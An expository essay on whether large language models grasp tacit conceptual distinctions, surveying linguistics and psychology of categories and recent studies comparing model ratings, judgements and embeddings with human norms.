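# Whether large language models can grasp fine conceptual distinctions that people cannot put into words

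## What it means to know a distinction without being able to state it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in their actions or judgments but cannot fully state. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without knowing which rule it breaks. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but hardly anyone can describe that face well enough for a stranger to do the same. Philosophers, psychologists and linguists have studied such knowledge since the middle of the twentieth century. Large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, raise the new question of whether a system that learns from writing picks up distinctions the writers could not have explained. If it does, a further question is whether anyone can recover those distinctions from the model's output or from the numbers it computes to produce that output.

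### The verbs that take "un-"

Most English speakers accept "untie", "unfold", "unwrap" and "unlock" but balk at "unhang", "unsqueeze" and "unclose", and they may find it hard to say what separates the two groups of verbs. People can take down a picture they have hung and open a door they have closed, so the rule can't simply be that "un-" goes with actions that can be reversed. Children have to find the pattern for themselves and sometimes miss it. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* (Ambridge, 2012) quotes a child who said "I'm gonna unhang it" while taking a stocking down from the fireplace.

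In *Grammatical Categories*, the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf (1945) called hidden word classes of this sort covert categories, or cryptotypes. An overt category, such as the English plural, is marked in nearly every sentence where it occurs. A covert category shows only in certain types of sentence, where its words need distinctive treatment. English adjectives are an example. Speakers say "large red house" and not "red large house", because adjectives of colour, material or nationality stand closer to the noun than adjectives of size, shape or merit. Place names are another example, since speakers say "I live in Boston" but not "That's Boston, I live in it". Whorf wrote that such classes "easily escape notice and may be hard to define", but they still govern how people talk.

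Whorf discussed the verbs that take "un-" in a separate essay. *Un-learning Un-prefixation Errors*, by Ambridge, Freudenthal and colleagues, summarises the idea that these verbs tend to share elements of meaning (covering, enclosing, attaching to a surface, circular motion, movement of the hands), but that no list of necessary and sufficient features defines the group.

Ambridge's 2012 study tested whether speakers respond to such a cluster. Eighteen adults, 18 children aged nine or ten and 18 aged five or six rated "un-" forms of 48 verbs on a five-point scale of smiley faces, with each child rating a third of the verbs. To measure the verbs' meanings, Ambridge used existing ratings from 15 English speakers, who had judged each verb against 20 features, such as "circular movement" or "A and B are separable". Li and MacWhinney's *Cryptotype, Overgeneralization and Competition* had used the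 same ratings for a small neural network that learned the prefix. Ambridge condensed the ratings into one score per verb, which predicted how acceptable all three age groups found the "un-" form, even after controlling for how reversible the action was and for whether, and how often, the form occurs in a corpus of 100 million words. The hidden class therefore seems to be psychologically real, but word frequency also matters. Among the forms that people reject, the "un-" form sounded worse the more common the plain verb and its substitutes were ("open" for "unclose"), so some of the intuition comes from having heard "open" thousands of times where "unclose" could have been used.

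The linguist Horn thinks the rule for "un-" verbs can be stated. In *Lexical semantics vs. lexical pragmatics*, he points out that many of the supposedly impossible verbs are in use: lawyers talk of trying to "unring the bell" once a jury has heard inadmissible evidence, and a country song has the line "How can I unlove you?" On his account, every "un-" verb names a completed change of state, and the remaining restrictions reflect how the world normally works. People seldom say "unboil" because they seldom have occasion to. By that criterion "unhang" should be possible, since taking down a picture completes a change of state, so people's reluctance to say it needs another explanation, perhaps the convenience of "take down". Whether or not Horn's rule is right, we can't conclude that a distinction is impossible to state just because ordinary speakers cannot state it.

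### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and his chief example was recognising a face. He added that witnesses who could not describe a face could still show police much of what they knew about it by choosing from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and chins.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives two examples of knowledge that is hard to put into words. The first is the meaning of the word "game". Board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball against a wall have no single feature in common, but overlapping similarities connect them, which he compared to the resemblances within a family. People explain the word by giving examples, and Wittgenstein did not consider this a substitute for some better explanation they had failed to find. The second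 is the aroma of coffee. He asked why nobody can describe it, and whether this is because we lack the words. People can fully describe any particular game and lack only a general rule, whereas they struggle to describe even a single aroma. Much of the argument over language models depends on which of these two situations one has in mind.

Psychologists and linguists later measured how people sort things into categories. In the early 1970s William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked for their names. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020) recounts that they agreed on the typical cups, mugs and bowls but were inconsistent about the objects in between, such as one too wide for a cup and too narrow for a bowl. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked the same people about category membership on two occasions and found that they disagreed with each other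 and with their own earlier answers, mostly about moderately typical items. A borderline case is therefore one on which competent people disagree or one person wavers. Eleanor Rosch studied differences among clear members of a category. Her participants readily rated how good an example each member was, and they broadly agreed, for instance, that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. This graded quality is called typicality, and people are quicker to confirm that something belongs to a category when it is more typical.

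These results damaged the old view that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does. Prototype theories replaced the definition with a summary of the category's typical features, so that a new item belongs if it is similar enough to the summary. In exemplar theories, people have no such summary and instead compare new items with particular instances they remember. This difference affects what "unstatable" means, because one could at least write out a prototype as a long list of weighted features, while someone who sorts by remembered instances has no rule to report.

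Two further experiments concern how people report the basis of their judgments. Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters without telling them that the strings followed an artificial grammar. Once told that there were rules, they sorted new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical well above chance, but could not say what the rules were. Critics, including Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau, later showed that knowing which pairs of letters may stand together accounts for much of this success, and that people can often report such pairs. So Reber's participants lacked the full grammar, but they had some knowledge that could be stated. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. Asked for their reasons, they cited the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position,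 and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. People who cannot tell why they made a judgment may still give a fluent and sincere explanation, which may be wrong.

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it is tacit. The first is knowledge that people could state with enough effort, but keep secret or never think to mention. The second is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. A physicist can explain how this works, but the explanation does not enable a beginner to do it. The third is communal knowledge, such as the sense of what one can say in a language and to whom. Nobody knows how to write this down, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. Collins doubted that machines could acquire this third kind, because they do not grow up in a society. His doubt is worth testing on language models because they learn from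 a very large record of how communities use words. If Horn is right, the "un-" verbs belong to the first kind.

### Sorting, stating, encoding, conveying

"Grasping" a concept can refer to any of four abilities. Sorting is classifying new cases as people do, including hesitating over the borderline cases where people hesitate. Stating is giving the rule. Encoding is carrying the distinction in some internal state, whether or not it ever shows in an answer. Conveying is getting someone else to sort the same way, by any means, such as words or examples. If words alone enable that person to sort new cases, the speaker has articulated the distinction.

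People often show one of these abilities without the other. Reber's participants could sort letter strings by whether they were grammatical, but could not state the grammar. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons that had little to do with their choices. Polanyi's witness conveyed a face that he could not describe.

By a fair standard, a model grasps an unstatable distinction if it sorts new cases roughly as people do, its internal states encode the distinction, and its answers depend on those states. It must also be true that no one, including the model, can state a rule that produces the same sorting. Sorting alone is weaker evidence, because the model might have memorised the cases or learned a surface feature that happens to correlate with the concept. Encoding alone may be information that never affects the model's answers. A model that states a rule but sorts badly has shown very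 little, because the proposals of Whorf and Horn are in print and a model can recite them without any feel for which verbs sound right.

If a model produces a rule that works, it has articulated the distinction, which is arguably more impressive than grasping it without words, but the distinction was statable all along. "Unstatable" always means unstated so far by the people who have tried. Sorting day-old chicks by sex was a stock example of a skill beyond words until researchers taught a good part of it with a page of instructions. Conveying a distinction by example falls between stating it and merely applying it. A model that picks examples from which a stranger learns to sort correctly has not stated the distinction, but it must have some sensitivity to where the boundary is to pick them well.

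### Can a test in words reach the ineffable?

One objection, if it holds, makes much of this untestable. Trott observes in *Language models and the ineffable* that a researcher can test a text-only model only by giving it text and examining the text it returns, or at most the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. To test for a piece of knowledge, the researcher has to turn it into a verbal task, which is impossible if the knowledge is truly ineffable. If someone can do it, the knowledge was expressible after all, and a model could in principle have learned the right answers from text without grasping what they describe. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores every suitable reply in a giant table and answers perfectly by looking them up. Trott still recommends stress tests that alter the task to see whether performance holds up. But he thinks the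 difficulty remains in principle, because many different inner workings can produce the same pattern of answers.

The argument is strong when applied to the aroma of coffee, though even there ineffability may depend on the language. Trott notes that English speakers are much less consistent in naming smells than in naming things they see, while the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name both equally well. The argument is much weaker when applied to games and "un-" verbs, because people can describe the cases even though they cannot state the rule. "Bart unclosed the box" can be written down as text, and so can a description of a pastime that may or may not be a game, or of two answers a teacher might give to a struggling pupil. An experimenter can compare people's verdicts on hundreds of such descriptions with a model's, without anyone having to state the distinction. Ambridge's study of verbs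 already has this design, with children in place of the model.

The reply does not answer everything Trott says. The test covers only what the writer thought to include, and a written account of a lesson leaves out the pupil's face and tone of voice, which may be what an experienced teacher relies on. Models that also take in pictures and sound reduce this limitation but do not remove it. A match between verdicts also does not show how the model reached them. Trott allows in a footnote that harder tests or a study of the mechanism might distinguish a memorised solution from the real one. Studying the mechanism means looking at what the model computes.

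### What there is to measure inside a model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Every layer then revises each token's list, first by mixing in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then by transforming each list on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next. The list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation, and it can have thousands of entries. The word "bank" starts with the same list in every sentence, but a few layers later its list in "river bank" differs from its list in "savings bank".

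An embedding represents a word or text as a list of numbers, so that researchers can measure similarity as distance. The idea is older than transformers and rests on the distributional hypothesis, which Emerson summarizes as the claim that the contexts in which an expression appears give information about its meaning. If the embedding of "robin" is closer to that of "bird" than the embedding of "penguin" is, the distances match people's judgment that robins are more typical birds, but they do not show where the category ends. Emerson argues that a single point cannot mark that boundary, and that a concept needs either a region of the space or a classifier that takes a thing and outputs whether the concept applies, preferably as a graded value that can represent uncertainty about borderline cases.

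A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They take, say, a thousand short texts that people have labelled as describing a game or not, record the model's activation for each, and fit a weight to every number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for games and low for the rest. Then they test the weights on texts they didn't use for fitting. If the probe does well on those, the activations carry the distinction, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can shift the activation in the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answers change.

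Mutual information needs no such training. It measures how much knowing one labelling of a set of items reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. If $X$ is the category that people assign to an item and $Y$ is the group it falls into when a researcher clusters the model's embeddings, then

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the share of items with human category $x$ and model group $y$. Take two human categories of equal size. If the model's groups match them exactly, the mutual information is 1 bit; if the groups have nothing to do with them, it is 0. If each group contains nine items of one category to every one of the other, it comes to about 0.53 bits, so 90 per cent agreement yields only about half of the available information. The measure works even when nobody can name the model's groups, which suits a distinction that nobody can state.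 But it sees only which group an item landed in. A model could score the full bit while treating the penguin as every bit as good a bird as the robin.

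## How model judgements compare with people's

Researchers can test whether a language model sorts cases as people do by asking both the same questions and comparing the answers. Psychologists have collected suitable human answers for decades because they need to know how people feel about the words used in their experiments. These collections, called norms, record ratings such as how pleasant people find the word "justice" or how strongly they connect "flower" with smell. Few raters could explain why a word deserves a 6 rather than a 5, but a group's average rating is fairly stable.

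### How close a match can be

Researchers usually use correlation to measure how closely a model's ratings match people's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a model that rates every word two points too high can still score 1.

Even a very good model will fall short of 1, because people disagree with each other. The fair target is a human ceiling, usually the correlation between the average ratings of two groups of people who rated the same words. Averaging hides a good deal of disagreement. If any two individuals correlate at $\rho$ and their quirks are independent, the averages of two groups of $n$ people correlate at

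$$r_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and 24 people in each group, this comes to 0.96. Some researchers instead compare the model with one person at a time, which is a much easier test. A model that correlated at only 0.8 with the average underlying everyone's ratings would still correlate at about 0.57 with a typical individual, which is higher than the 0.5 correlation between individuals.

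### Ratings on dimensions the researcher names

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, took about 4,442 words from two sets of human word ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven general dimensions, such as pleasantness, size and how easily the word calls up an image. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave matching instructions to four models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini) and ran each four times. They then tested whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than people's ratings matched each other's.

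GPT-4 passed on all seven general dimensions, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models passed on between two and four of the general dimensions and on none of the senses or body parts. This was the easier test, which compared models with one person at a time. Its ease is evident in the results for pleasantness, where all four models correlated better with individual people than people did with each other.

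Comparing one dimension at a time can miss how dimensions combine. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people think of pasta as more similar to noodles than to roses. Xu and colleagues therefore also used all the ratings in a domain to compute the distance between each pair of words, and compared each model's distances with each person's. The models again matched people best on the general dimensions. The GPT models matched people worst on movement, while PaLM and Gemini did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

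GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions that correlate with vision in people's ratings. This relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across dimensions, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. Training on images is a plausible reason for the improvement, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether images caused it.

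Newer models seem to have closed much of the gap with people on sensory ratings. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on 751 English nouns that people had rated on 14 dimensions, from colour and taste to morality and time. The models used the same seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged ten runs of each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest mean correlation with people's ratings across the dimensions, at 0.76. The table gives the correlations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five other models.

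| Model | All 14 dimensions | Senses | Self-motion | Social content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The two Gemma models, also from Google, differ mainly in size. One has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and the other has 4 billion. The small one rates social content fairly well but fails to identify which words go with colours, tastes and sounds. Size has a less consistent effect on ratings of movement. The self-motion scores vary widely between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the best on the senses, does very poorly here. Since this test covers movement with a single question, some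 models may interpret "self-motion" differently from the people who answered it. But Xu and colleagues found the same weakness with five questions about different parts of the body, so the wording is probably not the only cause.

It is unclear whether the best models have reached the human ceiling, which is how well a second human panel would agree with the first. *The Grounding Gap* puts this ceiling at about 0.89 in its main text, which would leave the best models somewhat short. An appendix puts it at about 0.78, which would mean Claude Sonnet 4.6 has roughly reached it. The lower figure fits better with the appendix's ceilings for the separate dimensions, which range from 0.62 to 0.91.

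Models also differ from people on concepts that do not depend on the senses or the body. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions. They then used the ratings to predict how closely listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. The results from human and model ratings differed most for animacy, emotion and socialness. In English, by contrast, social and emotional content is among the things models rate best. The language, the models and the use of brain recordings all differ, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but they do count against any simple rule that models fail only on what requires a body.

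### Properties that people mention unprompted

A rating task specifies which dimension the model should consider. In a property-listing task, participants see only a word and write down whatever features, situations or associations come to mind. For "art", someone might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues had already compared such lists for concrete things in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), using models that are now long out of date.

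Chlapanis and colleagues gave their 21 models the task, using 293 abstract nouns from an earlier German study. Each model listed four properties per noun, ten times. Another model then sorted the properties into four kinds: things one senses or does, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere verbal associations. The proportions of each kind gave every noun a profile, such as half feelings and a quarter social, which the researchers could correlate with the profile from people's lists.

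Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had the highest correlation, at 0.38 against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, so the models that did well on ratings had no advantage here. All the models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings. They produced about the right number of sensory properties overall, but attached them to different words than people did. Their profiles also resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. Results were similar on a second set of 236 abstract words, where the highest correlation was 0.36 against a ceiling of about 0.91. The models did somewhat better on 119 concrete words, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.53.

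The model that sorted the properties agreed with an expert on only 67 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for two human coders in the original study. This had little effect on the results. When people re-sorted the output of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. More runs would also have made little difference, since the smallest Gemma model scored 0.31 with ten runs and 0.32 with a hundred.

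Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover these dimensions when someone names them, but otherwise don't draw on them as people do. Training may instead explain part of the gap, because developers teach chat models to give informative answers, and a helpful list of the properties of "justice" probably reads more like a dictionary entry than like one person's passing thoughts. Either way, a model that can rate "justice" for emotion on request can sort by emotion, but this doesn't show that emotion plays the same part in its use of the word as in ours.

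### Typical events and changed contexts

People can judge at once, with no rule to go by, how likely it is that someone thanking their boss means it, or is in tears. To test models on such judgements, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, built 2,354 sets, each with a situation, a typical follow-up and a less typical one. GPT-4o wrote most of the follow-ups. Three people rated each follow-up on a four-point scale from very unlikely to very likely, and the researchers took the majority verdict, likely or unlikely. They tested ten models in 28 configurations. Depending on the configuration, they worked out the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the words, asked it directly, or had it reason in writing first.

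They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ the share one would expect by chance. Only GPT-5.4 with written reasoning got above 0.4 on both kinds of follow-up, with 0.43 on the typical ones and 0.51 on the atypical ones. Chi and colleagues read this as a lack of shared common sense. The numbers may make matters look worse than they are. If people and a model each call 90 per cent of the items likely, they will match on 82 per cent by chance alone, and a model that matches on 88 per cent earns a kappa of just 0.33. The typical follow-ups could well be lopsided in this way, since GPT-4o wrote them to be typical. We would also need to know how well one trio of people agrees with another before calling 0.43 poor.

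A second result, the models' inconsistency, is harder to explain away. The researchers later asked the models about some of the same events again, adding names and a line of dialogue. People mostly stuck to their verdicts, but GPT-5.4 with written reasoning was the only configuration that gave the same answer more than 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of follow-up. If a model's answer about how often people mean their thanks depends on whether the question names someone, the model does not have much of a boundary to compare with ours.

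The same researchers also tested a subtler distinction. Suppose a friend says, "Anahita thanked her boss. And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Listeners conclude that Anahita doesn't usually mean it. In an experiment with 575 people and 450 of the sets, participants drew this conclusion when the speaker added "And hey, guess what", and drew it more strongly when it reflected badly on Anahita. Without those words, they tended to judge the event more likely than before. For example, when told that she was in tears, they concluded that she cries more often than they had thought. Linguists explain that we expect speakers to mention only what is worth mentioning, though few listeners could state this rule. Six of the 28 configurations shifted their judgements in both directions as people did, and four of those six were larger models that reasoned in writing.

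What people count as typical also depends on details. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but not airplanes with broken engines. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, separate three things a model might do with such knowledge. It might memorise the plain statement, generalise it to new cases where the detail makes no difference, or adapt it where the detail does. They tested twelve openly documented models, from the Pythia and OLMo 3 families, on 199 pairs of a category and a feature. For each sentence opening, such as "Airplanes are", they measured how far the probability of "fast" fell below that of the model's favourite next word. A model that had learned the category properly should rank the openings in this order:

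1. airplanes with strong engines
2. airplanes
3. red airplanes (equal or a little lower)
4. airplanes with broken engines
5. slow airplanes

The Pythia models generalised well. The share of pairs for which the plain statement held up against an irrelevant detail as expected rose from 71 per cent in the smallest model to 96 per cent in two of the larger ones. The largest models were worse at adapting than the smallest, which gave the feature more weight in a strengthening context for 82 per cent of the pairs. The largest did so for about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that bigger models have memorised the plain statement so firmly that context no longer adds to it.

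The models reversed the last step in the expected order far more often than chance would predict. They ranked "broken engines" above "slow" for only 10 to 24 per cent of the pairs, so "fast" usually scored higher after "slow airplanes are" than after the version with broken engines. Perhaps "slow" makes "fast" more likely because writers so often use the two words together. The expected order may also be wrong. The researchers used human norms to choose about half the pairs, but they did not ask people to complete the sentences, so the ranking is their own expectation. *LECAT* therefore shows more about how consistently these models treat a category than about whether they treat it as people do.

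### The average answer and the spread of answers

Most of these comparisons reduce people's answers to an average or a majority. For a borderline case, this loses the interesting part, which is how people's answers are divided. Suppose 95 of 100 people call an apple a fruit and 55 of 100 call a tomato one, and we ask two models both questions a hundred times each.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
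|---|---|---|---|
| Is an apple a fruit? | 95% yes | 95% yes | 95% yes |
| Is a tomato a fruit? | 55% yes | 95% yes | 55% yes |

Both models answer "yes" to both questions, as most people do, so a test scored by majority gives them full marks. But model A treats the tomato as just as clear a case as the apple, and only model B has found the blurred part of the boundary. Entropy puts a number on the difference. It measures how unpredictable an answer is, and for shares $p_k$ it equals

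$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

People's answers have an entropy of 0.29 bits for the apple and 0.99 bits for the tomato, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. Model A's answers have an entropy of 0.29 bits for both. Averaging ratings can also hide disagreement, since an average of 4 on a seven-point scale can come from everyone answering 4 or from equal numbers of 1s and 7s. The correlation of 0.76 in *The Grounding Gap* is a correlation of averages, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

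Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, made an early attempt to study the blurred region using temperature words. They asked a small model called RoBERTa whether "It is 70 degrees in the living room" implies that the room is cool, warm or hot, and its scores were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.71 respectively. Across the scale, the scores shifted gradually from one word to the next, but they were noisy, and at 50 degrees Celsius the model scored "cold" higher than "hot". The researchers had no human ratings to compare with these scores.

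Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, did compare the spread directly. They took 2,000 Reddit comments in which three to five people had each marked the emotions they saw, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". All the raters agreed on a quarter of the comments, and no two raters chose the same label on another quarter. Four fairly small models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) labelled every comment 40 times. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

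They measured the distance between the two spreads with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the spreads are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. (For the tomato above, it would be 0.17 for model A and 0 for model B.) The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59, while a RoBERTa model trained on labelled comments from the same collection reached 0.30. The four models' answers became only slightly more varied on the comments that divided people. The correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained RoBERTa.

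With so few raters per comment, the human split is a rough estimate that a new set of raters would not reproduce exactly, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. RoBERTa scored 0.47, which suggests the four models missed some of what could be predicted about the split, unless part of RoBERTa's lead comes from having trained on some of the same comments. Inoshita and colleagues also point out that people disagree because they differ in background and in how they read a remark, whereas 40 samples from one model differ because of random sampling. The model's spread could be informative even if the model does not waver as a person does. But if its samples do not split more evenly on the cases that divide people, they carry little information about which cases those are.

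Even on comments where all the human raters agreed, the four models diverged from them by 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the models predicted disapproval far too often. Qwen3-8B had the lowest overall divergence, but partly because it defaulted to "neutral", which avoids large errors without tracking people's judgement any better.

### Published norms and telltale words

A model may match people's answers closely because those answers were in its training data. The Glasgow and Lancaster Norms are public, as are the norms behind *The Grounding Gap*, so a model trained on them could repeat some of the ratings without understanding the words. Xu and colleagues checked their results against further norms and found similar correlations on nearly all of them, but those norms are public too, so the check cannot rule out memorisation. Testing a model on the ratings of "unhang"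 and "unsqueeze" that Ambridge published in 2012 would raise the same problem.

The evidence is mixed. Chi and colleagues collected new judgments for their events, so no model could have memorised them, and agreement was modest. But they also asked a different kind of question, which may itself be harder. The human property lists, meanwhile, were public and the models still failed to reproduce them, so availability alone does not produce a match. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same kind of question about old words with published ratings and about words that people have only just rated.

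Another way to avoid the problem is to use invented words. Mun and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on children's stories in which they had planted two made-up facts, that "valins" are poor and that "pezzdens" are fast. When the model saw only the bare statements, repeated many times, it kept the association despite irrelevant details in 90 per cent of the checks, but a strengthening context raised the association in only 3 per cent. When it saw the facts in contexts that strengthened or weakened them, a strengthening context raised the association in 62 per cent of the checks, but the model kept it despite irrelevant details in only 35 per cent. Training on a mixture of all kinds of statement gave the best overall result, though only 51 per cent. Two facts in one tiny model are weak evidence about large models, but they show that a model can memorise a statement and still be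 unable to adjust it to the context.

A model may also match people by responding to telltale words. In the emotion study, each model's answers correlated with people's at 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people tend to express with the word "thanks". The correlations were only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, which often depend on what the writer is replying to and what they already knew. Inoshita and colleagues tested the idea by scoring each emotion on how openly the wording reveals it. The score combined how close the emotion's name was to the comments in an embedding with the share of comments that contained a word from a published list for that emotion. Across the 28 labels, this score correlated at 0.51 with how well the models agreed with people.

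That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The word list alone is the purer measure of wording, and it correlated at only 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with 28 labels. The embedding half may pick up meaning as well as vocabulary. People also reasonably take "thanks" as a sign of gratitude. To find out whether a model grasps anything beyond the cue, an experimenter needs cases where the cue appears without the concept, such as a sarcastic "thanks a lot", or the concept without the cue, such as a grateful message that never mentions thanks.

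## How category boundaries appear inside models

A model can match people's answers by relying on a telltale word or a memorised rating, so researchers also look for distinctions in the numbers it computes before answering. They can do this only with open models, which anyone can download and run. Most of their findings therefore concern models that are smaller or older than the ones that rate words best.

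### Classic categories in more than 40 models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with the embeddings of more than 40 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They digitised ratings from the experiments that made typicality a subject of research: two sets that Eleanor Rosch published in the 1970s and one from McCloskey and Glucksberg. Together, the ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture.

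They took two kinds of embedding for every item. A static embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for a word before its layers process it. A contextual embedding is the activation at some layer when the word appears in a sentence, in this case "This is a robin." When a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' embeddings.

The researchers used the k-means algorithm to see which items a model groups together. It places as many centre points among the embeddings as there are human categories, assigns each item to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its items. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers used adjusted mutual information to score how well these groups matched the human categories. This measure subtracts the information that two groupings would share by chance and rescales the rest,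 so that 0 means a chance match and 1 a perfect one.

Static embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, scored about 0.45 on average, and the best layer of each model about 0.55. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter Google model from 2018, reached 0.60, which equals or beats models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which reads the context on both sides of each word, whereas most current language models are decoders, which predict the next word from the earlier ones. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, two static methods from 2013 and 2014, rivalled the best layers of modern models. Telling birds from furniture apparently takes little more than knowing which words tend to appear together. The exact static score is doubtful, however, because an appendix lists much lower ones, none above 0.29 and many close to zero. The appendix also has negative values for a quantity that cannot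 be negative, so some of its columns are probably mislabelled.

Within each category, Shani and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity between each item's embedding and that of the category name, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For most models, the correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The table gives some of the correlations for Rosch's larger set of 552 items. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, and Phi-2 is a small model from Microsoft.

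| Model | Static embedding | Layer that sorted items best |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | (has no layers) |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

They conclude that language models capture the boundaries of categories but lose the fine distinctions within them. They also say that the layers that separate categories best are worse at preserving typicality. The table shows this for CLIP, BERT-large and Llama 3 70B, but the pattern isn't general. Among the 30 models with both figures for this set, 15 had a lower correlation at the layer that separates categories best, and 13 had a higher one.

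### Whether the model or the measure misses the nuance

The main typicality figures come from static embeddings, which are an odd place to look in a large decoder because they only have to provide a starting point for the layers. Llama also splits the average item into about 2.2 tokens, so its static embedding for a word may be an average of fragments that mean little on their own. Shani and colleagues found no relation between token counts and their results, however, so fragments are probably not the main cause. The contextual figures have a different weakness, because they come from the layer that sorted items into categories best. A layer that places all birds close together may well reduce the differences between them, and another layer may represent typicality better.

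Cosine similarity also depends on every number in the embedding. Suppose a model used only two numbers per word, the first for how typical a bird is and the second for something irrelevant. Let "bird" be (1, 5), "robin" (1, 1) and "penguin" (0, 4). The cosine similarity to "bird" is 0.83 for "robin" and 0.98 for "penguin", which wrongly makes the penguin the more typical bird. Comparing only the first numbers would give the correct order. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and most of them are unrelated to how typical a bird is.

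Word2Vec scored between 0.35 and 0.44 on the three sets of ratings by the same measure, so the measure isn't useless. But it may suit Word2Vec better than a decoder, because Word2Vec's training directly optimises closeness by pushing words with similar contexts towards similar lists of numbers. A decoder is trained only to predict the next word. Its later layers can pick out whichever numbers are useful for that, so overall closeness may not matter much.

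Other ways of reading a decoder do better than this. *SimLex-999*, a standard set of human similarity ratings for pairs of words, has long been hard for static embeddings. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), FastText, an older static method, correlated with those ratings at 0.46, and embeddings with a separate vector for each sense of a word correlated at 0.51. Representations from Llama 3 70B did substantially better than both. People and models may also judge similarity differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples where people matched "cat" with "meow", which goes with cats, while models matched it with "rat", which is the same kind of thing. The examples are few, and the paper offers the idea only as a possibility, but no single distance measure could reproduce both ways of judging.

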